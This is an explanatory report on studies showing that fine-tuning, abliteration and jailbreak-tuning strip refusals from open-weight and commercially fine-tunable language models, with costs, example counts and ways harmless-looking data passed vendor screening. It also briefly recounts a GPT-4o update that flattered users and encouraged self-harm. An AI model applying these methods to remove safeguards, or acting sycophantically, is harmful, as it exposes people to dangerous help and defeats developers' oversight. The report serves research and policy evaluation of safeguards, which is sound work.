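# Demonstrations that fine-tuning removes AI safety training: their value as policy evidence and their risk as instruction

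## Safety training, open weights and fine-tuning

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on enormous collections of text, then train them further to refuse requests for dangerous or illegal help. This second stage is called safety training. Since 2023, researchers have shown repeatedly that a little more training, known as fine-tuning, undoes it. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to remove nearly all refusals from a Meta model (*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, 2023). *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists four more such studies, including one that needed roughly a hundred training examples and one on a model that its developer had never released for download.

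Researchers presented these demonstrations as warnings to developers and governments. But a reader with bad intentions learns from the same papers that safety training can be removed, and roughly how much it costs to do so. Whether publication was worthwhile depends partly on how training makes a model refuse requests and on who can train it again.

### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a network of connected nodes in which each weight sets the strength of one connection. Training means showing the network examples and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong.

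Most of that adjustment happens in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across billions or trillions of examples. For a leading model, this takes weeks or months on at least tens of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but has not been trained to refuse requests for it.

Llama 2, which Meta released in July 2023, is a good example because Meta described its training in unusual detail and several of the removal demonstrations used it. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) report in *Llama 2* that they pre-trained the models on 2 trillion fragments of text, using about 3.3 million hours of chip time for the whole family. They excluded some sites full of personal information but chose not to filter out toxic text, reasoning that an unfiltered model is more useful for jobs like detecting hate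 speech and needs fewer examples later to learn safe behaviour. They acknowledge that, as a result, nobody should deploy the base model without substantial further safety work.

Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, is the base model plus that work. Meta first had people write good answers to sample requests, 27,540 in all, and trained the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning being the general word for further training of an existing model on a comparatively small set of examples. Next came reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually shortened to RLHF. People compared pairs of answers and marked the better one, more than a million times over. From those choices Meta trained a separate program, a reward model, to give any answer a score. In its simplest form the training minimised this quantity:

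loss = −log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

Here r is the score, x is the request, y_c is the answer that the person chose, y_r is the one they rejected, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one, so minimising it brings the scores closer to human judgement. The chat model then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

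Meta used the same methods for safety training. Annotators wrote requests designed to draw out bad behaviour, together with safe replies, and Meta added these to the supervised examples. It stopped after a few thousand because the model's safe replies were already more detailed than the average annotator's. It then relied on RLHF. Annotators wrote harder requests and picked the safest of several answers, and Meta trained a second reward model on their choices, because helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict and it is hard to capture both in a single score.

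The last technique, safety context distillation, relies on a model answering more cautiously when its instructions begin by telling it to be responsible. Meta collected answers that the model gave under such an instruction, then trained it to give them without one. This sometimes made good replies vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it above the original.

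The resulting model refuses harmful requests. In an example from Touvron and colleagues, an early version of the model wrote a scam email on request, while the final version declined and explained why. On ToxiGen, a standard test for toxic language, the share of toxic outputs from the largest model fell from 24.6% before fine-tuning to 0.01% after. Meta also had more than 350 people probe its models for failures. Over several rounds on the smallest version, the number of successful attacks per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. As Meta added safety data, however, the model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that sounded alarming, such as one for a recipe for a sweet called Christmas Crack.

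This was a serious effort by the standards of 2023. But every part of it works by adjusting weights in response to Meta's examples, and anyone else's examples can adjust them again in the same way. Safety training mostly teaches the model when to withhold what it learned in pre-training, and most of that knowledge remains. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has it.

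### What changes when anyone can download the weights

Llama 2 is an open-weight model, meaning that Meta published its trained parameters, or weights, and anyone can download, run and alter them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline, so the common label "open source" overstates what is released. The missing parts are hardly needed to remove safety training, since the weights are enough.

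Anyone who has a model's weights can resume training where the developer stopped. Most people who do this have ordinary aims. In its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gave the example of adapting a model to a language or culture that its original training neglected. Such customisation takes far less skill, money and computing power than building a model from scratch, and the agency expected the gap to widen.

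Fine-tuning is cheap largely because of low-rank adaptation, a technique introduced in *LoRA* (Hu et al., 2021). It leaves the original weights frozen and trains only a small set of added numbers that modify their effect. On GPT-3, a large OpenAI model of the time, it could cut the amount of numbers to train by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

Adapting a model to a neglected language and removing its refusals are mechanically the same operation, which complicates policy. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open-weight models still require substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so for now the risk that someone removes their refusals is concentrated among well-resourced actors.

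A developer can do very little about a fault discovered in an open-weight model after its release. Casper and colleagues compare two models from OpenAI. In April 2025, the company updated GPT-4o, which it ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI then restored the previous version. If a similar fault had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it but could not have reached the copies on other people's machines. Other people can also distribute copies without the developer's help. Mistral, a French company, released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point of control. NTIA saw some room for legal takedown requests for models so large that people tend to run them in commercial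 data centres, but this would not cover models small enough to run at home.

Safety training has to be removed from an open-weight model only once. One person can fine-tune the refusals away and share the altered copy, and everyone who downloads it gets a model without safeguards, with no need for any skill in training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a matter of shared international interest because the risks cross borders and the safeguards are fairly easy to remove.

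Refusal is also only one of the protections in a commercial chatbot. Companies commonly add filters, which are separate programs that check the user's input and the model's reply before it is sent, and block either one if it looks harmful. These filters work because the company runs them, whereas someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out. Meta released Llama 2 with sample code for such checks, a licence, and a use policy forbidding unlawful uses. Although a conscientious business would adopt all of these, someone intent on misuse would ignore them.

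The model's own training is the remaining safeguard that stays with the weights after release, so its durability matters much more for open-weight models. Meta evidently took the decision to release Llama 2 seriously, since it held back a 34-billion-parameter version that it had not had time to test enough. But it tested the models as it had built them. Lermen and colleagues observed that the Llama 2 paper describes the safety training and testing at length but does not discuss the possibility that someone would remove the safety training by fine-tuning.

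### Fine-tuning without the weights

Some developers keep their model weights private but sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads a file of examples, the developer trains a version of the model on them using its own machines, and the customer sends requests to that version through an API (a software interface) without receiving the weights.

A vendor that fine-tunes and hosts a model for customers has several chances to intervene that Meta gave up when it released Llama 2. The vendor can inspect the examples before training on them, test the altered model before giving the customer access, and filter every request and reply once the model is in use. Casper and colleagues add that such a vendor can verify who its customers are, watch for misuse and enforce its policies, as a last resort by closing an account, which also ends the customer's access to the model.

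Still, a vendor that can intervene may not do so, or may not do it well. Lermen and colleagues describe an experiment on OpenAI's service in which Qi and colleagues broke down safety training with a tiny set of examples. Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could accidentally weaken refusals. If so, inspecting the uploaded examples is not enough, and a vendor also has to check how the altered model behaves.

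*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* says closed models have this problem too, but calls removal "far cheaper and irreversible when weights are public". It seems right about irreversibility, but its claim about cost is weaker, given how few examples Qi and colleagues needed to remove safety training.

### Three claims that the debate runs together

Arguments about this research tend to conflate three claims: that people can remove a model's safety training, that removing it leads to serious harm, and that publishing the fact that it can be removed changes what legislators, developers or misusers do. Someone can accept any one of these and doubt the others.

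Experiments have nearly established that people can remove a model's safety training. Casper and colleagues make the stronger claim that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make removing them laborious.

Harm is much harder to establish. Removing a model's refusals does not by itself teach it anything dangerous, so the harm depends on what the model could already do, whether anyone uses it, and how much it adds to what a search engine or another model offers (its marginal risk). Lermen and colleagues judged the misuse risk from the models of their day to be limited, and based their case on more capable future models. That judgement is now dated, because by 2026 Casper and colleagues could cite estimates that the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by only 6 to 12 months, while developers of closed models were reporting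 that their own systems approached critical risk thresholds. Casper and colleagues also note that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. This is strong evidence that people alter open models to do harm, but weaker evidence that a language model without refusals leads to the biological or cyber attacks that dominate the policy debate.

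Showing that fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards does not by itself prove the case for restricting open weights. NTIA accepted in 2024 that hostile actors can fine-tune the safeguards out of open models and share the results, but it concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. In its *Public Safety* chapter, the agency conceded that technical understanding of how well different safeguards work was limited, and that the protections available to closed models might turn out to matter a good deal.

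Publishing these demonstrations could inform policy, help misusers, or have no effect on either. A legislator might learn that safety training is no basis for trusting an open release, and a misuser might learn that a weekend's work will remove it. But hobbyists may have worked out the method without reading any safety research, and governments may have acted, or failed to act, for other reasons. Lermen and colleagues withheld some of their materials, which makes sense only if they expected some readers to act on what they published.

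The more harm a model can do without refusals, the more useful these papers are, both to governments as a warning and to misusers as instruction. If such a model is nearly harmless, the papers are of little use to either group. If it is dangerous, they will probably stay useful as models improve, since a method that works on one generation may well work on the next.

The question is whether the demonstrations informed policy more than they instructed misusers. Evidence that they informed policy would be changes in laws, government reports and release decisions traceable to the research. Evidence that they helped misusers would be signs that the makers of uncensored models, which are altered versions that rarely or never refuse, learned something from the papers that they would not soon have found out themselves.

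## Laboratory experiments on downloadable models

Between October 2023 and July 2024, four studies tested whether fine-tuning removes refusals from open-weight models, and all four found that it does. In each, the researchers counted how many harmful requests from a list a model refused, then fine-tuned the model and repeated the test. They also gave both versions some ordinary exams, because a model badly damaged by fine-tuning may stop refusing but also be useless. The hardest parts were choosing the requests and deciding what counted as a refusal.

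### One hundred examples

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, fine-tuned eight chat models on 100 harmful questions paired with compliant answers. The models came from five organisations, including Meta, and each had about 7 or 13 billion parameters. The researchers then asked every model 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware. They had kept these three subjects out of the training examples to test whether the models would answer kinds of harmful question they had not just seen. An automatic filter picked out the obvious refusals, and the researchers checked the remaining answers by hand because they had noticed that a model sometimes refuses in one sentence and complies in the next.

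Before fine-tuning, the two Llama 2-Chat models answered none of the questions, while the most permissive model tested, Falcon-7B-Instruct, answered 25.5%. Afterwards, every model answered at least 98%. Yang and colleagues also varied the number of examples used to fine-tune the larger Llama model. It answered 93% of the questions after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500. By their count, Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make the same model safe.

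The change also spread beyond the training examples. These were all in English, yet the altered Llama model answered 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. The original had answered 19 to 20% in those languages, so Meta's safety training was already weaker outside English. Each example was also a single question and answer, but the altered models were still giving unsafe answers at the second turn in 28 of 30 longer conversations. A model could hardly have learned all this from 100 separate answers, so it seems more likely that the fine-tuning weakened a general tendency to refuse.

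Fine-tuning did little damage to the models' scores on six standard tests of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, reading and other skills. No model's average fell by more than one point, and a few rose, although the larger Llama model's mathematics score dropped from 43.1 to 40.6.

Two annotators also graded that model's answers for harmfulness and put 76% of them in the top category, "extreme harm". This result is hard to interpret because the grade reflects how alarming an answer looked to the annotator, and Yang and colleagues do not suggest that either annotator could tell working malware from a plausible imitation.

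### BadLlama and the problem of counting refusals

Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) studied one model, Llama 2-Chat 13B, in *BadLlama* and measured their results more carefully. They first tested it on AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had published earlier that year. The original model refused 99.03% of the instructions, while the altered version, which they named BadLlama, refused 2.11%, or 11 instructions. With three tries at each instruction, which is apparently what they mean by "3-shot generation", BadLlama refused none and the original still refused 98.65%.

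The researchers had a low opinion of AdvBench because it contained almost nothing on biological weapons or other large-scale harms, and 24 of its instructions were slight variations on a single request about bombs. They therefore scored it with a simple method, searching each answer for stock refusal phrases such as "I cannot". Phrase matching is quick and anyone can repeat it, but it counts every answer without a stock phrase as compliance, including refusals in unusual words and pure nonsense.

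The researchers built their own test, RefusalBench. They chose seven kinds of misuse, including hate speech, harassment, cybercrime and weapons, and wrote sample requests for each. OpenAI's GPT-4 then produced about ten variations on every sample, for a total of 783 requests. RefusalBench is broader than AdvBench, but because so many of its requests are variations, it probably contains only about 80 distinct ideas.

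Gade and colleagues hired three contractors to judge whether each answer from Llama 2-Chat, BadLlama and WizardLM-uncensored was a refusal. WizardLM-uncensored is an uncensored derivative of Llama 2 that other developers had already shared. The contractors saw the answers in random order, without knowing which model had produced each one. The researchers decided the 3% of cases where the contractors disagreed. Llama 2-Chat refused almost every request. WizardLM-uncensored followed 60 to 80% of requests, depending on the category, and BadLlama followed 99.5% in most categories and 90% for hate speech.

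A model can also avoid a request without refusing it, by answering a slightly different and more innocent one. Gade and colleagues called this a deflection. To catch such cases, they had one evaluator rate every answer as completely unhelpful (0), moderately helpful (0.5) or very helpful (1). BadLlama averaged between moderately and very helpful, and WizardLM-uncensored averaged about moderately helpful. Of all the measurements in the four studies, this comes closest to measuring the quality of the answers, but it rests on one person's opinion, and nobody checked the answers against the facts.

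BadLlama's general ability held up on eight common performance tests. It did slightly worse than the original on most and slightly better on one.

### Larger models and a baseline that moved

Lermen and colleagues extended the work to all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters, and to Mixtral, a model from Mistral. The original 70-billion-parameter model refused 744 of the 783 requests in RefusalBench, and their altered version refused 5. The altered version also refused 5 of the 520 requests in AdvBench.

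When Lermen and colleagues first announced the result in 2023, they reported 618 refusals on RefusalBench for the original model and 3 for the altered one. The original's refusal rate rose from 79% in that account to 95% in the paper, though both describe the same experiment. The paper does not explain the revision, and both accounts give the same list of phrases for detecting Llama's refusals. The change does not weaken their conclusion, because a higher starting rate makes the fall steeper. Still, 126 answers changed category, which is a good reason not to take the exact percentages in this literature too seriously.

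The researchers searched for refusal phrases in both models' answers. For the altered model only, a person also read every answer and added any refusals the search had missed. If the search also missed refusals by the original model, that model refused more often than the paper reports, and the paper understates the effect of the fine-tuning.

The researchers also wrote 103 requests about copyright after the fine-tuning was finished. Nothing in the training data resembled these requests, which implies that the other seven categories did resemble it. Including the copyright requests raises the altered model's refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, which means that it refused roughly a dozen of the 103. The loss of refusals therefore carried over to unfamiliar requests, but not quite completely. The experiment by Yang and colleagues provides stronger evidence on this point, because they tested only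 on subjects that they had left out of the training data.

Unlike the two earlier studies, Lermen and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with a simple jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model answers despite its training. The jailbreak alone lowered Llama 2-Chat's refusal rate on AdvBench to between 35 and 55%, so anyone could already get part of the effect of fine-tuning by rewording requests. Fine-tuning made compliance reliable, and the altered 7- and 70-billion-parameter models refused nothing under the same wording.

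Scores on two multiple-choice tests of general ability changed too little to matter. MMLU consists of exam questions in 57 subjects, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best completes a short passage. The 70-billion-parameter model's score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 out of 1 on MMLU and from 0.82 to 0.83 on HellaSwag. Mixtral's score fell from 0.683 to 0.676 on MMLU and from 0.859 to 0.853 on HellaSwag.

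Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*, also removed the safety training from Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. He compared three techniques, including abliteration, which edits a model's weights directly instead of retraining it on examples. The fastest technique took one minute on the small model and 30 minutes on the large one, on a single chip. He tested the results on HarmBench, a set of 510 harmful requests, and a separate program judged whether each answer did what the request asked. The success rates were comparable to those of the best known jailbreaks, and exam scores barely changed.

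Volkov acknowledges that a model with a high success rate might be producing gibberish, because the rate captures "an attempt to reply, not the quality of reply". He judged the answers reasonably good by eye and left a proper comparison to a later version. He also counted 11 ways of measuring success in the literature on defeating safeguards, 8 of which used purpose-built lists of requests. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even when they look similar.

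### Willing to answer and able to help

These experiments leave little doubt that fine-tuning made the models willing to answer requests they had previously refused. The studies differ on details of scoring, but refusals fell from nearly all requests to nearly none, a drop large enough to show up even with quite sloppy measurement. The experiments provide much weaker evidence about whether the models could then help with anything dangerous.

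How well the refusal rate reflects what an altered model can do depends partly on the kind of misuse. A threatening letter, abuse or a false news story can do harm even if its writer has no expertise, so a misuser mainly needs a model that does not refuse. Hate, harassment and misinformation account for 363 of the 783 requests in RefusalBench, so the refusal rate is a fair guide to the altered model's abilities for nearly half the test. Gade and colleagues expected the most harmful uses of Llama 2 to involve deception, harassment, persuasion and disinformation.

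Weapons and hacking are different, because the instructions have to be correct to do harm. A fluent, confident recipe that is wrong still counts as compliance on all of these tests, and a non-specialist would probably rate it as helpful. None of the four studies had experts check whether such answers would work. It seems quite possible that many wouldn't have, given the limits of 2023 models.

The exams fill only part of this gap. They show that the altered models could still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test, but not that they could write several pages of accurate instructions. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, fine-tuned Llama 3 models to remove refusals and then asked them harmless trivia questions that called for written answers. Another language model typically rated these answers 10 to 30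 percentage points worse than the original models' answers, with smaller losses in larger models. Multiple-choice scores hardly changed. Abliteration, which they also tested, did little damage to the written answers. The stable MMLU scores in the earlier papers therefore do not rule out that fine-tuning made the models worse at writing the instructions a misuser would want, although BadLlama's helpfulness ratings suggest that it did not make them useless.

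The four studies also do not estimate marginal risk, because they compared models only with other models. To measure it, researchers would have to give one group of people the altered model and another group only the internet, and see which got further with a suitable task. Lermen and colleagues did not claim to have estimated it, and cited work by RAND and OpenAI on biological threats to support their view that the risks were still limited.

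The refusal counts are enough to support the claim that safety training can be removed, so these gaps do not make the demonstrations misleading. But a 0.6% refusal rate does not mean that the other 99.4% of responses would lead to successful crimes.

### How dangerous capability grows with size

Dombrowski and colleagues tried to put willingness and ability into one number. Ideally, they write, one would ask a model realistic high-risk questions and have experts mark the answers. They knew of no such test, and publishing one could itself be a security risk. They settled for a substitute:

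effective dangerous capability = compliance rate × accuracy

The researchers measured the compliance rate with 283 requests about biological attacks, 312 about chemical attacks and 516 about cyber attacks, and a program judged the answers. They measured accuracy with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions that are harmless themselves but cover related knowledge. Because a model might refuse even these, they counted as its answer whichever of the four options it assigned the highest probability. The safety gap is the difference in effective dangerous capability between a model without its safeguards and the same model with them.

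They applied this to Llama 3 models of 1 to 405 billion parameters and to Qwen 2.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, of 0.5 to 72 billion. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards did not significantly change it. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the altered models complied with up to 95%.

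Suppose that the smallest and largest models both comply with 5% of requests before their safeguards are removed and 95% after. The smallest model's score then rises from 0.03 to 0.52, and the largest model's from 0.04 to 0.81. The two look equally harmless until the safeguards are removed, when the larger one scores much higher, entirely because it had more knowledge to begin with. Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in both families, with one exception: the original Llama 3.3 at 70 billion parameters already complied far more often than its relatives.

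The best available argument that the early demonstrations matter more with time is that models are becoming more capable. Refusals look much the same in testing whether a model is weak or strong, and fine-tuning removes them from both, but the strong model has greater capabilities that its refusals were withholding.

A model that knew no biology, guessed among the four options and never refused would score 0.25 on this measure, so a score above zero doesn't necessarily indicate knowledge. Multiplying the two rates also assumes that a model is as accurate on harmful open-ended requests as on harmless multiple-choice questions. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that if it is less accurate, their measure overstates the danger. They also caution that two model families are too few to establish a general pattern. They have shown that larger models contain more relevant knowledge and that refusals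 conceal this, but not that the largest model could guide anyone through building a weapon.

### The position in 2026

Newer models have not proved much harder to alter. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, most of them with 8 billion parameters or fewer. They tried 40 variations of each attack on each model and kept the most damaging one, reasoning that a determined attacker would also keep trying. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complied with the request and how specific and convincing it was. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its most damaging attack.

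They also dealt with the gibberish problem Volkov had raised, by counting an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell by no more than 10%. When they dropped this condition, some models appeared very harmful by the usual score but had lost much of their ability, and would probably have been of little practical help to a misuser. This is direct evidence that refusal tests alone can exaggerate how dangerous a model is. Even under the stricter rule, an answer judged "convincing" may be incorrect.

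Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist this sort of tampering, and they failed too. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that developers of such defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. Developers seem to have tended to test their defences against attackers who give up early. Bengio and colleagues regard the approach as promising but hard to make robust.

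There is less public evidence on the most capable open-weight models, and some of it is second-hand. According to Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, researchers from Constellation, Brown University and several other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, a leading Chinese open-weight model, in April 2026. They found that its dual-use capabilities were similar to those of two closed models, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, but that it refused far fewer requests about chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons. They also ran a fine-tuning demonstration with under $500 of computing. If that account is right, many more people could alter a leading model than Tse and colleagues' warnings about cost and expertise suggest, even if running one remains expensive.

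Its successor, Kimi K3, may have had weaker safeguards to remove. Forkast, a trade news site, reported on a test in which the model attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The test measured ability directly, which none of the 2023 studies did. Removing refusals also matters less here, because a misuser gains nothing by fine-tuning away a refusal that the model doesn't give.

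*Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 article in CTC Sentinel by Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, describes a pilot study of how models handle requests that could help terrorists. Abliterated open-weight models had almost no guardrails left. This finding, too, is about models' willingness to comply. Bengio and colleagues expect many users to lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards themselves, so ready-made uncensored versions matter.

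The most encouraging results come from limiting what a model is able to do instead of training it to refuse. If a model never learns the dangerous material, fine-tuning has much less to uncover. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes models of 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had filtered such material out of the pre-training data. These models still resisted hostile fine-tuning after 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, apparently referring to the same work, reports a more than tenfold improvement over methods applied after pre-training.

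These models are small by current standards, and filtering suits biology better than areas such as programming, where harmful and ordinary knowledge overlap heavily. A filtered model can also get the missing material from outside. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of a model connected to an online search tool, and Tse and colleagues note that a user can restore removed knowledge by including it in a prompt.

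## Experiments on commercial fine-tuning services and the vendors' response

In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Because OpenAI did the training, it could inspect the data beforehand and the altered model afterwards. Four studies published between October 2023 and July 2025 tested whether this control kept the model's refusals in place. Mostly it did not, although in later tests OpenAI's checks stopped some attempts that would have got through in the first.

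### Ten examples

In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat directly from its weights. They then gave both models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI's and Meta's policies forbid. GPT-4 read each answer alongside the policy and scored it from 1 to 5 (most harmful). The harmfulness rate is the share of answers that scored 5. This measure is stricter than counting every answer that isn't a refusal, because vague or evasive answers don't raise the rate.

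The researchers trained the models on three kinds of data. The first paired openly harmful requests with compliant answers. The second contained nothing openly harmful but encouraged the model to put obedience first. The third consisted of ordinary public datasets, such as Alpaca and Dolly, that developers use to make models more helpful.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, harmfulness rate before and after | Llama 2-Chat 7B, before and after |
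|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 obedience examples (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset had its own standing instructions to the model, which the researchers kept the same before and after training.

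Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, removed most of its safety training. Llama 2-Chat was slightly more resistant, giving harmful answers to about 80% of test prompts after training on 50 examples. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so both models had become more compliant in general, as Yang and colleagues also found using 100 examples.

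The obedience examples are a bigger problem for vendors because neither OpenAI's public moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of the ten. Yet they damaged GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards about as much as ten openly harmful examples did, and they damaged Llama 2-Chat's more. A vendor could therefore read every uploaded example, find nothing wrong, and still return a model without working safeguards.

Qi and colleagues acknowledge that these scores measure inappropriate content, not how much harm it would do. The same is true of the scores in the experiments on downloadable models.

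### GPT-4

OpenAI's next model, GPT-4, was a harder test because it was much more capable and OpenAI screened the data that customers uploaded. In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the model on 340 examples and tested it on 59 requests that broke OpenAI's terms of service. The original GPT-4 answered four of them (6.8%), all mild, such as a request for tax advice. The fine-tuned model answered 94.9%. One of the researchers judged the answers without knowing which model had written them.

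The test requests came from the same two collections as the training examples, so this result alone is weak evidence about unfamiliar requests. The researchers therefore wrote 16 harder ones. The altered model answered ten immediately and the other six after further conversation, while the original model kept refusing those six.

An uncensored derivative of Llama 2, a weaker model than GPT-4, wrote the answers in the training data. Fine-tuning on those answers did not reduce GPT-4's performance to the weaker model's level. GPT-4's MMLU score fell from 82.0% to 81.3%, and no score on the five ordinary tests fell by more than three points. The experiment also suggests that open-weight and closed models are less separate than the policy debate tends to assume, because output from an open-weight model whose refusals had been removed helped to remove a closed model's refusals.

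In *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs*, Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues (2023), mostly at FAR.AI, uploaded 10 or 100 openly harmful examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI's filter rejected them for GPT-4 but accepted the same data for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers then tried harmless data. Training on 100 questions with answers labelled safe raised GPT-4's harmfulness rate on AdvBench from 0.8% to 71.2%. Training on a thousand ordinary instructions raised it only to 1.3%, but the most damaging combination of harmless datasets raised it to 80.8%.

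These figures come from test requests that the researchers worded to encourage an answer. The original GPT-4 still refused almost all of them. The fine-tuned model that scored 80.8% on these requests scored only 3.5% on plain ones. Fine-tuning had made it much easier to persuade, but someone who tested it only with plain requests would probably have passed it as safe. The wording also explains why unaltered GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 63.7% here and only a few per cent in the tests by Qi and colleagues, so the two papers' percentages are not comparable.

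### Three vendors in 2025

By 2025 these results were out of date, because vendors had improved their screening and released new models. In *Jailbreak-Tuning*, also from FAR.AI, Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried again on the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic let customers fine-tune. These included GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and, through Amazon's Bedrock service, Claude 3 Haiku. OpenAI and Amazon screened the training data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

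The researchers combined fine-tuning with jailbreaks and tested the models on StrongREJECT, a set of 60 harmful requests. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1, giving refusals 0 and rating other answers on how specific and convincing they were. The strongest combination brought models from all three companies close to 1. Without fine-tuning, the jailbreaks they tried scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models. Fine-tuning on plain harmful data was also less effective, with GPT-4o scoring about 0.35.

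Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general ability kept roughly their original MMLU scores, while GPT-4.1 mini scored somewhat lower. In several cases, fine-tuning removed safeguards more easily from newer models than from older ones. The researchers conclude that any company releasing a fine-tunable model should assume it is also releasing an "evil twin" with the same abilities and no safeguards.

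That conclusion is a reasonable planning assumption, but it goes further than the evidence. StrongREJECT distinguishes direct, detailed answers from evasive ones, but the researchers point out that it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct or complete. They also tested only questions and answers, not models that act on a computer. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest model on the list and, judging by its name, the oldest, so the results for it may not hold for models that Anthropic never offered for fine-tuning.

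On Google's unscreened service, training on openly harmful data alone made Gemini 1.5 Flash about 50 percentage points more harmful than training on the data prepared for the screened services. For Gemini 2.0 Flash the difference was only 10 to 20 points, because the data prepared for the screened services already brought that model close to the maximum. So screening can limit the damage even when it fails to prevent it, but it helps less if fine-tuning easily makes the model harmful.

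### Losing safety by accident

Qi and colleagues found that customers can also lose a model's refusals without trying. After training on the benign datasets Alpaca or Dolly, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the most harmful grade of answer to between a quarter and a third of the test requests. Training on harmful examples raised that share to about 90%, so most of the safety training evidently survived the benign datasets. But unlike someone who removes refusals deliberately, a company that builds a tutoring app for schoolchildren might not know that any were gone, because it could reasonably assume that all the safety training had survived and never check.

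The way fine-tuning works makes this less surprising. In its standard form, it minimises

loss = −Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ)

where uᵢ is a request in the customer's data, aᵢ is the answer the customer wants, and p is the probability that the model gives that answer. The loss falls as the wanted answers become more likely. Nothing in the formula rewards the model for continuing to refuse a harmful request, so refusals survive only if the adjustments happen to leave them alone. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why they often do not. The model may simply forget part of its earlier training, or examples that always reward a helpful answer may pull against examples that taught it to withhold one.

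The loss was also uneven across subjects, as requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently became more likely to succeed than others, on both models and with every harmless dataset. The researchers could not say whether the original safety training had neglected these subjects or whether pre-training was the cause.

Later work has found the same problem in newer models. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained three open-weight models on school-level mathematics problems and on database code, then tested them on the harmful requests that Qi and colleagues had written. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.5% of the requests before training. After the longest training, it complied with 14.5% if trained on mathematics and 45.0% if trained on code. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the rate rose from 12.1% to 31.6% and 52.8%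 respectively. Shorter training did less damage, but longer training generally made the models better at the task, so customers face a trade-off between safety and performance.

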